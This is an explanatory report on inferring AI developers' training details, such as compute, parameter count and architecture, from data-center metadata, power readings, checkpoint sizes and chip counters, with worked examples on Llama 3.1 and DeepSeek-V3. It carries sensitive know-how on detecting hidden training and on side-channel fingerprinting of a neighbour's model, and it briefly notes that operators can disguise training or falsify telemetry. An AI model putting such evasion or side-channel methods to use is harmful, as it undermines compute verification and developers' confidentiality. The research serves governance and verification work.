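# Competitive Intelligence in the Metadata of AI Training Runs

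## What a training run records and who can read it

A large AI model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and a training run is the computation that sets them. Software feeds the model text in tokens, pieces of about three quarters of an English word, and adjusts the parameters after each batch so that the model predicts the text a little better. Training the largest models takes weeks or months on thousands of specialized chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs).

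A training run leaves metadata, such as records of which chips ran, when they started, how much power they drew and how much traffic passed between them. These records contain none of the developer's code, data or finished parameters. Data center operators routinely collect them to bill customers and find broken machines. Competitive intelligence is the practice of working out a rival's products and plans from information the rival has not hidden, and AI developers hide a good deal that someone could perhaps work out from metadata. Governments want some of the same records to enforce rules that apply only above a certain amount of training computation.

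### From the first step to the finished model

Every training step has the same parts. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the model and measure how wrong its predictions are. In the backward pass, they compute the gradients, which show how a small change to each parameter would affect the error. The chips then exchange gradients so that each works from the same total, and a routine called the optimizer updates the parameters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary step takes about 20 seconds in Meta's training on roughly 100,000 GPUs. Because the chips compute and pause almost in unison, their combined power draw rises and falls with the steps. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a way to smooth these swings, reports that the power draw of an Nvidia H100, a common training chip, falls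 by 80 percent within milliseconds when it switches from computing to communicating.

A model of this size does not fit on one chip, so engineers divide the work, usually by combining three methods. In data parallelism, several copies of the model each process a different share of the text and exchange gradients at the end of each step. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers of the model on different chips, which pass intermediate results forward and gradients back. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside a layer, which causes so much traffic that engineers typically keep it within one server, as Jiang, Ren and colleagues explain in *LLMPrism* (2025). Developers of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, can also spread the experts over different chips. The division stays fixed once a job begins, so roughly the same pattern of traffic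 recurs at every step.

Hardware fails often in large training runs. Salpekar and colleagues put the rate at one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. Developers therefore periodically save a copy of the partly trained model, called a checkpoint, to storage, and restart from the latest one after a failure.

All of this describes pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of text. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning system. The developer trains the model on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives a score for them. The developer also tests the model at points during training and at the end.

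*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) gives an unusually full timetable for a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its data, code and training logs. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the reasoning model. Pre-training took about 47 days, first on 512 GPUs and then on 1,024, and ended with two short phases, one on selected text and one on long documents. Post-training took the other nine days or so, and the team ran each stage several times with different settings.

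An observer would see one long, steady job followed by several shorter ones. The work also changes, because reinforcement learning requires the model to generate a lot of text. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop the Olmo 3 models, finds that generation takes most of the time and energy. It also counts about 4.9 million GPU-hours spent producing synthetic training data on a separate supercomputer. Pre-training the 32-billion-parameter model took just under a million GPU-hours by the published chip counts, though on newer chips. Someone watching only the main cluster would have missed a large part of the work.

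### Five kinds of record

The scheduling record logs which job ran on which chips, when it started and stopped, and whether it failed. The scheduler adds an entry whenever a job changes state. A large run cannot start until every server it needs is free, so a single entry shows how many chips it uses. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the scheduling software maker Lablup, describes a cluster of 504 Nvidia GPUs in 63 servers, on which the Korean developer Upstage trained Solar Open, a mixture-of-experts model with 102 billion parameters. Over 73 days, the logs recorded 224 sessions that used more than one server, along with their failures, retries and excluded machines. Billing records show the same activity in less detail, listing the hardware a customer rented and the hours of use.

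Telemetry is the measurements that equipment reports continuously while it runs. On the Solar Open cluster, monitoring software collected about 751 different measurements every 30 seconds, including each chip's utilization, temperature, power draw and memory errors. Meta's engineers fetch traces of the communication between GPUs every 5 to 20 seconds to find the machine that is slowing the others. Performance counters inside the chip provide finer detail by counting the instructions it has executed, but *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) notes that reading them may require the manufacturer's own tool.

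Power meters sit at several points between the chip and the grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) distinguishes the evidence available at each point. Meters on a rack or a main switchboard capture electrical behavior inside the building. A recorder at the grid connection captures only the total, so a drop in computing and a switch to backup power can look identical. Sampling rates also differ. Utilities' ordinary substation readings arrive about once a second, and their specialized grid sensors report 30 or 60 times a second. The laboratory probe in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) took ten million samples a second from a single GPU.

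A network flow record is a switch's entry for one transfer. It gives the start time, source, destination, switches on the route, size and duration, but not the content. Switches can produce these records continuously by copying parts of the passing traffic to a separate server, without involving the customer's software. Jiang and colleagues used one minute of records to work out which GPUs belonged to the same job. The records omit tensor-parallel traffic inside a server because it never reaches a switch.

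Each checkpoint appears in the storage readings as a burst of writing while the GPUs briefly pause. Lablup found 523 checkpoints in 55 days of readings taken every 30 seconds, with each server writing about 20 gigabytes per checkpoint. The interval between saves was about 134 minutes during pre-training, rose to 199 when Upstage moved to longer texts, and fell to 82 in a last phase with the longest texts. Lablup could match intervals to phases because Upstage had published its training plan. Someone with the same readings but without the plan would have known that something changed, and on which day, but not necessarily what.

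### Who can read them

Access to these records is very uneven. In the table, the inspector's column describes proposals and not existing practice.

| Record | Host operator | Electricity supplier | Inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling and billing | Yes | No | From the host |
| Chip telemetry | At some hosts | No | Logs from the chip |
| Power | Yes, inside the building | Total at the grid connection | Own sensors |
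| Network flow | Yes | No | Taps on the network |
| Storage writes | Where it runs the storage | No | Checkpoints that the developer keeps for inspection |

The host operator, the company that runs the data center, can see the most. *Governing Through the Cloud*, which drew on providers' privacy policies and interviews with six providers, concludes that hosts already collect billing data, power draw and traffic volumes between servers, and that some collect readings from individual chips. It also finds that hosts normally cannot access code, data or training settings. Customers often try to withhold other details too. On the platform that Jiang and colleagues studied, customers did not tell the host how many machines a job used or which type of parallelism it followed, so the host's engineers turned to flow records.

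The Solar Open cluster's cloud operator, SK Telecom, shared one monitoring system with Upstage, Lablup, Nvidia and the storage company VAST Data, because some faults could be understood only by comparing readings from all five companies. This arrangement cut one start-up delay from more than eight hours to less than eight minutes, but it also let a chipmaker and a storage vendor follow a developer's training run.

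Other customers of the same host receive none of these records, and hosts take care to isolate customers from one another. That leaves side channels, which are physical or timing effects of the computation. If two customers share a server or a network link, one may notice the other's activity because its own work slows down.

An electricity supplier can measure a training site's power use from outside the building without anyone's permission. In *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift*, Mishra, Delaree and colleagues (2026) analyzed readings that the utility Dominion Energy takes 30 times a second at a 100-megawatt AI training site. The pattern of consumption changed abruptly every few days, which they attributed to changes in scheduling, parallelism and training configuration. Their method detects when a change happens but doesn't identify its cause. Analysts can badly misread such data. Cheerla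 and Yogarathnam recount that Dominion's engineers first mistook a regular swing in their long-term record, with one cycle every two and a half seconds, for a fault in the grid's stability.

Less frequent readings may still show which sites are running the same training job. In *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) propose a test for whether the loads at several substations rise and fall in step, as they would if one job spanned several campuses. So far they have tried it only on a simulated grid. The electricity supplier may also learn less from its readings in future. Some utilities now cap the size of rapid power swings, and a rack with the *EasyRider* equipment turns a sudden drop into a gradual change over tens of seconds. Engineers designed the equipment to protect the grid, but it would also obscure the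 timing of the training steps.

An inspector is a person or body entitled by law, treaty or contract to check how a data center is used. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early and detailed plan for such inspections. Chips would occasionally log a copy of the parameters held in their memory, the developer would keep a transcript of the training, and inspectors would check the logs from a random sample of chips against the transcript. Inspectors could establish the total computation and certain properties of the data and settings, while the developer kept the parameters, data and settings themselves confidential.

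Later proposals rely more on equipment outside the chip. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider network taps and power sensors, along with interviews and whistleblower programs. An inspector who distrusts the operator has reason to prefer such devices because the operator can falsify a chip's own telemetry. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe, for example, needs no cooperation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) favors limits on the bandwidth between chips, which inspectors could check with physical access but without seeing the code. Baker and colleagues concede that much of the technology does not exist yet, and that unrestrained verification could itself compromise sensitive information.

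### Why regulators want the records

Metadata matters legally because the amount of computation used in training can trigger regulation. Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. A US executive order of 2023 required reports on large training runs and large clusters until the next administration revoked it in January 2025. Computation appeals to lawmakers because it requires conspicuous equipment and can be counted, although it is only a proxy for what a model can do. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that these rules all relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no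 independent technical check. Of the 20 mechanisms that Ansari reviews, hosts' metadata and billing records are the monitoring methods most immediately available, while tamper-resistant meters on the chip still need years of development.

### What developers keep secret

A record that could confirm a reported total could also help a rival estimate the model behind it, and developers guard such details closely. The best-known case is OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. In a passage that IBM reproduces in its catalog of AI risks, the company cited competition and the safety implications of large models as its reasons for giving "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute", the dataset or the training method. Other developers have disclosed more. Meta published the size of its largest Llama 3 model, 405 billion parameters, and the 16,384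 GPUs and 54 days it took to train.

Developers often still don't disclose which hardware they used for training. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, June 2026), a Hugging Face study, examined the documentation, papers and code of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's model-sharing site and found no sign of the training chips for more than 40 percent of them. The true share may well be higher, because the study treated the use of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, as strong evidence of training on Nvidia chips, and people also use CUDA to run models that are already trained. The study also covered only models that anyone can download, and it looked for the make of chip, which is less sensitive than the number of chips or the length of the run. Among developers of closed models, public reports have linked both OpenAI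 and Anthropic to chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, but neither company discloses which hardware trained which model.

How much of this secrecy remains depends on whether an outsider can use the metadata to infer the model's size, its architecture, the run's progress and the release date. Estimating size means estimating the total number of parameters and, for a mixture-of-experts model, the smaller number used for each token. Architecture includes whether the model is a mixture of experts and how many layers it has. Progress means which stage the run has reached and whether it is going well. The release date depends on a business decision as much as on the computation. Someone who noticed the end of Olmo 3's pre-training would have had about nine days' warning of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, but the team then trained an improved version, Olmo 3.1.

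## Calculating model size from chip counts and running time

Scheduling and billing records give the number of chips in a training run and the hours they ran. Someone who also knows the type of chip can estimate the run's total computation with one multiplication, usually to within a third or so. Estimating the model's size from that total is much harder because it requires guessing how much text the developer used, which varies widely between developers.

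### Two formulas for the same total

Starting from the hardware, the calculation is:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

The peak speed comes from the chip's specifications and depends on how precisely the chip stores its numbers. For the H100, NVIDIA lists 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Utilization is the share of that speed the run achieves, and it is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Billing records don't include utilization, but an observer with power measurements may be able to work it out. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's explanation of how it fills gaps in its database of AI models, puts typical utilization in large training runs at 30 to 50 percent. If the run is typical, an analyst who assumes 40 percent will overestimate utilization by at most a third.

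Starting from the model, the calculation is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) explains where the 6 comes from. In the forward pass, the chips multiply each parameter by a number and add the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter for every token. The backward pass takes about four more because, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, the chips do two calculations for each layer, each about as large as that layer's forward pass. One finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and the other how it depends on the layer's inputs, a result the chips use in the previous layer's calculations. The optimizer's update adds little because it happens only once per step, after the chips have processed millions of tokens.

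The formula leaves out the computation for attention, the part of the model that compares each token with earlier ones. This computation grows with the length of the text. For the largest Llama 3 model, attention adds between 4 and 9 percent to the total with texts of 8,192 tokens, depending on how one counts, and about two thirds with texts of 131,072 tokens. Developers usually train on such long texts only for a short phase near the end, so the error over a whole run is small.

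### One equation with two unknowns

The total computation determines only the product of parameters and tokens. A total of 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP could mean a model with 405 billion parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens, or one with a third as many parameters trained on three times as many tokens. To choose between them, an analyst needs a rule that relates parameter count to token count.

The best-known rule comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models to find out how to get the best model for a fixed amount of computation. They concluded that developers should increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion, and that the large models of the time had far too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens,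 using the same amount of computation as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, and its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb.

With 20 tokens per parameter, the second formula becomes compute = 120 × parameters², so the number of parameters is √(compute / 120). Because of the square root, an analyst who overestimates compute by a factor of two overestimates the model's size by a factor of only about 1.4. Rounding a reported compute total therefore hides the model's size less than it hides the compute.

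### Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B is a good test because Meta published both the inputs to the calculation and the model's size. Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a copy of Meta's model card, lists 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours for the 405-billion-parameter version, or about 78 days on 16,384 GPUs. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), also mentions a 54-day period, but this was only the part of pre-training over which engineers counted interruptions. Using 54 days as the length of the whole run would leave out nearly a third of the GPU-hours.

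At an assumed 40 percent utilization, the hardware formula gives:

30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion FLOP per second × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10^25, so the estimate is about 16 percent too high. The published total implies an average utilization of about 35 percent over all the GPU-hours, rather than the assumed 40 percent. Meta reports 38 to 43 percent for the configurations it used, but that range doesn't account for interruptions to the job. Meta says only that useful training took up more than 90 percent of the elapsed time. The GPU-hours may also include some post-training.

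An error of 16 percent hardly matters to a regulator checking whether the run passed the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A rival's estimate of the model's size would be less accurate. Assuming 20 tokens per parameter, 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP implies about 600 billion parameters, about 50 percent more than the model has. Better information about utilization wouldn't help much, since Meta's exact compute total would still give about 560 billion.

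Most of the error comes from the assumed ratio of tokens to parameters. Meta used 15.6 trillion tokens, or 38.5 per parameter. It still followed the principle behind Chinchilla. Its engineers ran their own experiments on small models, and the results pointed to 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens for the budget, a ratio of about 41. The best ratio seems to depend on the data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the 2022 result, cites research in which the best ratio was lower for higher-quality data. Meta also found that at large budgets a somewhat larger or smaller model performs about equally well, so a developer can choose the size partly for other reasons.

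### Why the ratio has drifted

Many developers now train on far more tokens per parameter than would give the best model for the training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as deliberate overtraining. The developer uses extra computation to train a smaller model, which then costs less to run. Epoch AI's table of models with published details lists 248 tokens per parameter for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and 554 for its 32-billion-parameter sibling. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio in models that anyone can download grew about threefold a year from 2022 to 2025, and recent ones had reached about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. For mixture-of-experts models, that figure counts only the active parameters, those used for a given token.

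The choice of ratio changes the answer a great deal. Here is what the same estimate of 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP implies under four different assumptions:

| Tokens per parameter | Where the ratio comes from | Implied parameters | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Chinchilla | 605 billion | 12 trillion |
| 41 | Meta's own experiments | 423 billion | 17 trillion |
| 248 | Qwen2.5-72B | 172 billion | 43 trillion |
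| 400 | DeepSeek-V3, active parameters only | 135 billion | 54 trillion |

An analyst could probably rule out the last two rows, because they require more text than developers are known to have used. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists the token counts of 15 models, and the largest is 36 trillion, for Alibaba's Qwen3 series. The Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters all used that many tokens, so their ratios run from 4,500 to more than 21,000. This suggests that an analyst who knows roughly how much text a developer has would do better to skip the ratio and divide the computation by six times the number of tokens to estimate the model's size.

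### What a checkpoint adds

A storage record can remove the need for a guess. A 16-bit number takes up two bytes, so the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model fill 810 gigabytes. An observer who saw a write of that size, and knew that it held only 16-bit weights, could halve the number of bytes to get the exact parameter count. The observer could then use the compute formula to estimate the number of training tokens. For Llama, 4.4 × 10^25 divided by 6 × 405 billion is about 18 trillion, while the true figure is 15.6 trillion. The token estimate has the same 16 percent error as the compute estimate, because this method doesn't take a square root, which would have reduced the error.

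Checkpoints saved during training usually hold the optimizer's data as well as the weights, because the developer needs both to resume after a failure. Meta and DeepSeek both used the AdamW optimizer, which keeps two running averages for every parameter. If the developer saves the weights and both averages as 32-bit numbers, each parameter takes 12 bytes, compared with two for a 16-bit weight alone. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using 32-bit weights and 16-bit averages, which take eight bytes per parameter. A separate 16-bit copy of the weights would add another two. A full checkpoint of Llama 3.1 405B could therefore take about 3.2 to 5.7 terabytes. An observer who saw 4.9 terabytes and assumed the checkpoint held only 16-bit weights would conclude that the model had 2.4 trillion parameters.

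The readings that Lablup published from the Solar Open cluster allow a rough check. At 20 gigabytes per server, a checkpoint came to about 1.26 terabytes if all 63 servers took part. That is a little over 12 bytes for each of the model's 102 billion parameters, close to what 32-bit weights with two 32-bit averages would need. Dividing the checkpoint size by 12 bytes per parameter would have given 105 billion parameters, within 3 percent of the actual count, while dividing by 2 bytes would have given 630 billion.

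To estimate model size from checkpoint size, the observer needs to know how the developer saves checkpoints, or to see the size of both a checkpoint and the final weights. A developer who exports only the weights at the end of training, to run or publish the model, produces a much smaller file than the earlier checkpoints. The ratio between the two sizes suggests the checkpoint format but doesn't prove it, since some developers export weights in eight bits. The observer also has to add up the writes from every machine. Meta's GPUs each saved between one megabyte and four gigabytes per checkpoint, so multiplying one GPU's share by all 16,384 GPUs could give a total anywhere from about 16 gigabytes to 65 terabytes.

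### DeepSeek-V3

The total size of a mixture-of-experts model can't be calculated from its training computation alone, because each token uses only some of the parameters. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts 11.5 billion parameters in a typical layer, of which 11.3 billion belong to 257 experts. Each token passes through only nine of those experts, leaving the parameters in the other 248 unused.

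The amount of computation depends on the active parameters, so both *ÜberWeb* and Epoch AI use the active count in the formula. DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An analyst who knew this total exactly and applied the 20-token rule would infer a model of 166 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The inferred parameter count is a quarter of the model's total count and four and a half times its active count.

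In practice the analyst would start from GPU-hours, and the number format can then cause another error. Pre-training took 2.664 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed in this arithmetic but slower links between chips. At 40 percent of the 16-bit peak, that gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and 178 billion parameters, close to the result with the exact total. But DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. An analyst who learned this and applied 40 percent to the 8-bit peak would double the estimate of computation to 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP and put the model at about 250 billion parameters. The added information would make the estimate of computation worse, because DeepSeek achieved only about 17 percent of the 8-bit peak.

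An analyst can estimate the parameter count from the size of a checkpoint. At 16 bits each, the 671 billion parameters take up about 1,340 gigabytes. (*Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* gives 1,250, counting in binary gigabytes, and confusing the two units would put the size off by 7 percent.) If the model were dense, meaning that it used every parameter for every token, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would be enough for only 0.8 trillion tokens, or 1.2 per parameter. GPT-3 and Gopher had ratios about that low, but Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that such ratios waste compute. A well-informed developer is unlikely to have repeated this in 2024, so the model is very probably a mixture of experts.

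The analyst can also estimate how sparse the model is, meaning how small a share of its parameters it uses at a time. This requires both the GPU-hours, which give the computation, and the checkpoint, which gives the total number of parameters. Most of the large models from 2024 in Epoch AI's table used between 7 and 18 trillion tokens. Dividing the computation by six times those token counts gives 30 to 78 billion active parameters, or 5 to 12 percent of the total. The true share is 5.5 percent.

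However, this method can mistake a dense model for a mixture of experts if the analyst gets the number of bytes per parameter wrong. The analyst who misread the 4.9-terabyte checkpoint of Llama 3.1 405B as 2.4 trillion parameters would calculate that the computation was enough for about 3 trillion tokens, or 1.2 per parameter. The same ratio showed that DeepSeek-V3 was a mixture of experts, so the analyst would confidently report that Llama was one too, although it is dense. Anyone who combines the two records has to establish the number of bytes per parameter first.

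### How Epoch AI handles the uncertainty

Epoch AI has probably made more estimates of this kind than anyone else, mostly from papers and press reports. Epoch AI says its database covers 3,731 models and includes training computation for 38 percent of them. It has a published utilization rate for only 63 models.

When a developer has published the size of the model and the amount of data, Epoch AI prefers to count operations, because that avoids guessing the utilization. Otherwise it multiplies chip-hours by peak speed and an assumed utilization. For Llama 2 70B, an earlier Meta model, the hardware method gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP at 40 percent utilization, and counting operations gives 8.4 × 10^23. If a developer has published neither kind of detail, Epoch AI fits a curve to the test scores of models whose computation is known, and uses it to estimate how much computation a model with the new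 score probably needed. This is less reliable for models that differ a lot in data or training method.

Epoch AI gives each record one of three labels, each of which stands for a 90 percent confidence interval. "Confident" means within a factor of three either way, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. An estimate is still labeled "confident" if the utilization has to be guessed, but a missing number format can lower it to "likely." For example, MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model for a week on one GPU but did not report the number format, which leaves the computation uncertain by a factor of four. The estimate for GPT-4 is "speculative" because it rests on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time.

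These classes suggest how much a host's records would help a rival. An outsider who relies on rumors about the hardware may misjudge the computation by a factor of 31, and therefore the model's size by a factor of five or six, even with the right guess about tokens per parameter. Billing records contain the chip type, chip count and running time that the outsider lacks. For a rival who had these details and knew the number format, the only remaining uncertainty about computation would be the utilization rate, but the number of tokens would be as uncertain as before.

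### Reinforcement learning and long post-training

Both worked examples come from 2024, when pre-training accounted for nearly all the computation. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours out of 2.788 million, less than 0.2 percent. Reinforcement learning has since lengthened post-training, which the formulas fit badly.

Reinforcement learning involves generating a lot of text, and generating a token requires only a forward pass, which takes about two operations per active parameter instead of the six used in pre-training. The chips also work less efficiently. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* notes that when the model generates text for users, memory access rather than computation limits the speed, because each expert handles only a few tokens at once. The same is likely to hold when a model generates text for its own training. An hour of reinforcement learning can therefore involve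 much less computation than an hour of pre-training on the same chip.

Suppose a developer spends half its GPU-hours on pre-training at 40 percent utilization and half on reinforcement learning at 10 percent. An analyst who applies 40 percent throughout overestimates the computation by 60 percent. The analyst also can't apply the 20-token rule or its successors directly to the total, because they describe pre-training only. Splitting the hours by phase would help, which a scheduling record may allow but billing totals would not. Epoch AI's figures for training time cover every phase, including reinforcement learning.

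Work outside the main run causes larger errors. The Olmo 3 team spent about five times as many GPU-hours on synthetic data as on pre-training its 32-billion-parameter model. Someone who saw only the combined GPU-hours would overestimate the pre-training roughly sixfold and the model's size by a factor of about 2.4, ignoring the difference between the chips used for the two jobs. An estimate can also be too low. A developer may spend months on new post-training for a model it finished a year ago, and an observer could infer almost nothing about the model's size from that project's GPU-hours.

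Shavit listed the share of training steps that use reinforcement learning as something an inspector could establish from the training transcript, rather than from GPU-hours. Checkpoint size is a more reliable guide to parameter count than the compute formulas, because post-training normally adjusts a model's existing parameters without adding new ones. An observer who knows how many bytes each parameter takes can therefore get the same parameter count from a checkpoint in the last week of reinforcement learning as from one in the first week of pre-training.

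## Laboratory tests of chip counters and power measurements

From chip counts and running time alone, an analyst has to guess at utilization and can learn nothing about a model's layers. Telemetry might help with both. In laboratory tests, researchers have used chip counters, power, heat and electromagnetic signals to tell training from other work almost every time, to estimate the amount of computation with a typical error of about 10 percent, and to recover the layers of small models. Developers have most reason to worry about the recovery of layers, but those experiments were done on one chip at a time, with models that had already been trained. None recovered the architecture of a large model from its training run.

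### Why training shows up in the power draw

A GPU draws more power when its arithmetic units are busy than when they wait for data, so each kind of work has its own power pattern. For *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), Wang, Singh and colleagues recorded 1,788 runs of fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further. Most runs used four GPUs of the same type, and the team measured each GPU's power ten times a second. The forward pass appeared as a short stretch of high power. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic, so it lasted longer, and its power varied more. When the software saved a checkpoint, most computing stopped and the power fell and stayed low until the save finished. Someone with a power meter could therefore time the checkpoints without access to the storage system.

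The optimizer's update at the end of each step differs from the earlier phases in that the current dips briefly and deeply. Gargiulo and Kulp attribute this to memory speed, because the chip spends most of the update moving numbers in and out of memory and does little arithmetic. Inference (running a finished model) involves neither this update nor a backward pass.

Individual layers leave traces too, but on a much shorter timescale. A GPU runs a network as a series of small programs, roughly one for each operation, and must finish each before starting the next. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, found that the current drops sharply at each boundary, while the chip waits. Between the drops, the signal depends on the kind of operation and the amount of data, but not on the values in the data. A language model performs the same few operations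 in every layer, so an observer with fast enough equipment could in principle count the layers by counting the repetitions.

The level of power draw is a poor guide to a large model's size. Wang and colleagues found that larger models, larger batches and longer texts raised the power only until the GPU approached its limit. After that, extra work mostly made the run longer. Two very different models could therefore draw about the same power on a fully loaded cluster.

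### Telling training from other work

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports the broadest test of chip counters. Rahman and Tajdari read nine counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data center chip. The counters, which the GPUs provide without slowing down, measure how busy the processor and the memory are, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the rest of the server. Of the runs, 867 were training, 352 inference and 185 other work, such as physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

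Rahman and Tajdari's classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy using 30 seconds of readings, and did almost as well with five seconds. It missed about 1 percent of the training and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other work. When they trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it scored at least 99.4 percent. Classifiers trained on a single consumer GPU did much worse, often scoring below 50 percent on data center chips, so building such a monitor requires recordings from varied hardware.

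In a separate test, 101 of 286 configurations of non-training work had the same balance of arithmetic and memory traffic as training, so the pattern over time was essential for telling them apart. To separate training from inference, the classifier therefore uses only the shape and rhythm of the readings, not the absolute levels of power and memory use.

Gargiulo and Kulp got a similar result from outside the chip. They clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, on models it had not seen before. Accuracy was still about 95 percent when they reduced the sampling rate from ten million readings a second to 38,000, because most of the useful signal changes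 slowly. Their inference recordings cover only prompt processing, not the token-by-token generation of an answer.

An operator can disguise training as something else with some success, though this usually makes the training slower or less efficient. In these tests, however, classifiers detected most of the disguises once they had been trained on similar ones.

Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs, all in one server, rather than a cluster. An inspector is more likely to have a meter on a rack or a whole building than on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated building-level metering in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Their detector looks for the rhythm of training steps in the building's total power. With at least two meter readings a second, it found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs within five minutes and raised false alarms in 1 percent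 of cases.

The simulation assumes about one step a second, and the detector searches for rhythms between roughly 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. The 20-second steps that Meta's engineers reported for 100,000 GPUs are far slower than that, although the detector might still pick up shorter cycles within each step. Other machinery with a similar rhythm would also set it off. Even a correct detection would teach a rival little. The rhythm depends on the model's size, the batch size, the division of work and the hardware, so a rival couldn't work out any one of them from the rhythm alone.

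### Estimating the amount of computation

An energy reading could replace the guess about utilization. If each operation costs about the same amount of energy, then:

computation ≈ (energy above idle − fixed overhead) ÷ energy per operation

In 2026 a researcher tried this on two linked V100s, a data center GPU several generations old. A script imitated language-model training in 88 configurations that differed in the number and width of the layers, text length and batch size. The researcher used two thirds of the configurations to find the energy per operation and the overhead, then tested the formula on the rest, and repeated this with 200 random splits.

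With power readings alone, the median error was 12.9 percent. Adding memory activity and the traffic between the GPUs raised it to 15.1 percent, although the researcher had expected these signals to improve the estimate. A small neural network that used all three signals and the length of the run had the lowest error, 10.4 percent.

This is better than assuming 40 percent utilization, which can be wrong by a third. The improvement would help a regulator more than a rival, because most of the error in a rival's estimate of model size comes from guessing the ratio of tokens to parameters.

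The experiment was also small. Every run used the same two chips, the same 16-bit number format and a model that fitted in 16 gigabytes of memory. A different chip or number format would need new constants. The energy per operation also varies with batch size. Wang and colleagues found that larger batches use less energy per token because they spread fixed energy use over more work, and the V100 estimates got worse when the batch size fell outside the range used to set the constants.

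A host operator could deal with much of this by running known models on its own machines and measuring the energy they use. An electricity supplier has no such machines, and the energy total it measures also includes cooling and other equipment. Either may learn little new from the energy total of a large run that keeps its GPUs near their power limit, because energy use then grows mostly with running time, which billing records already show.

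### Recognizing a model from a list

A host's other customers normally can't see a developer's telemetry unless they share a GPU with that developer. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides one chip into isolated slices, which a cloud provider can rent to different customers. The power and temperature sensors still measure the whole chip, and a customer on one slice can read them without special permissions. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) studied what such a customer could learn about a neighbor's model.

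The team ran language and image models on an A40, a data center GPU, and recorded power and temperature about seven times a second for two minutes. It ran each model 100 times, then trained a classifier on 80 of each model's recordings and tested it on the other 20. For eight published language models from four families, the classifier identified the right family 89 percent of the time on average. For eight image models, the average was just under 85 percent. When the team ran unrelated work on the same chip, the accuracy for language models stayed at about 89 percent.

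Within a family, the classifier identified the number of layers or attention heads with 100 percent accuracy. Attention heads are parallel copies of the calculation that compares tokens with one another. On nine models that the team had built, with 6 to 48 layers in each half, the classifier always got the number of heads right. Its accuracy on the number of layers was 100 percent in two groups and 96.25 percent in another.

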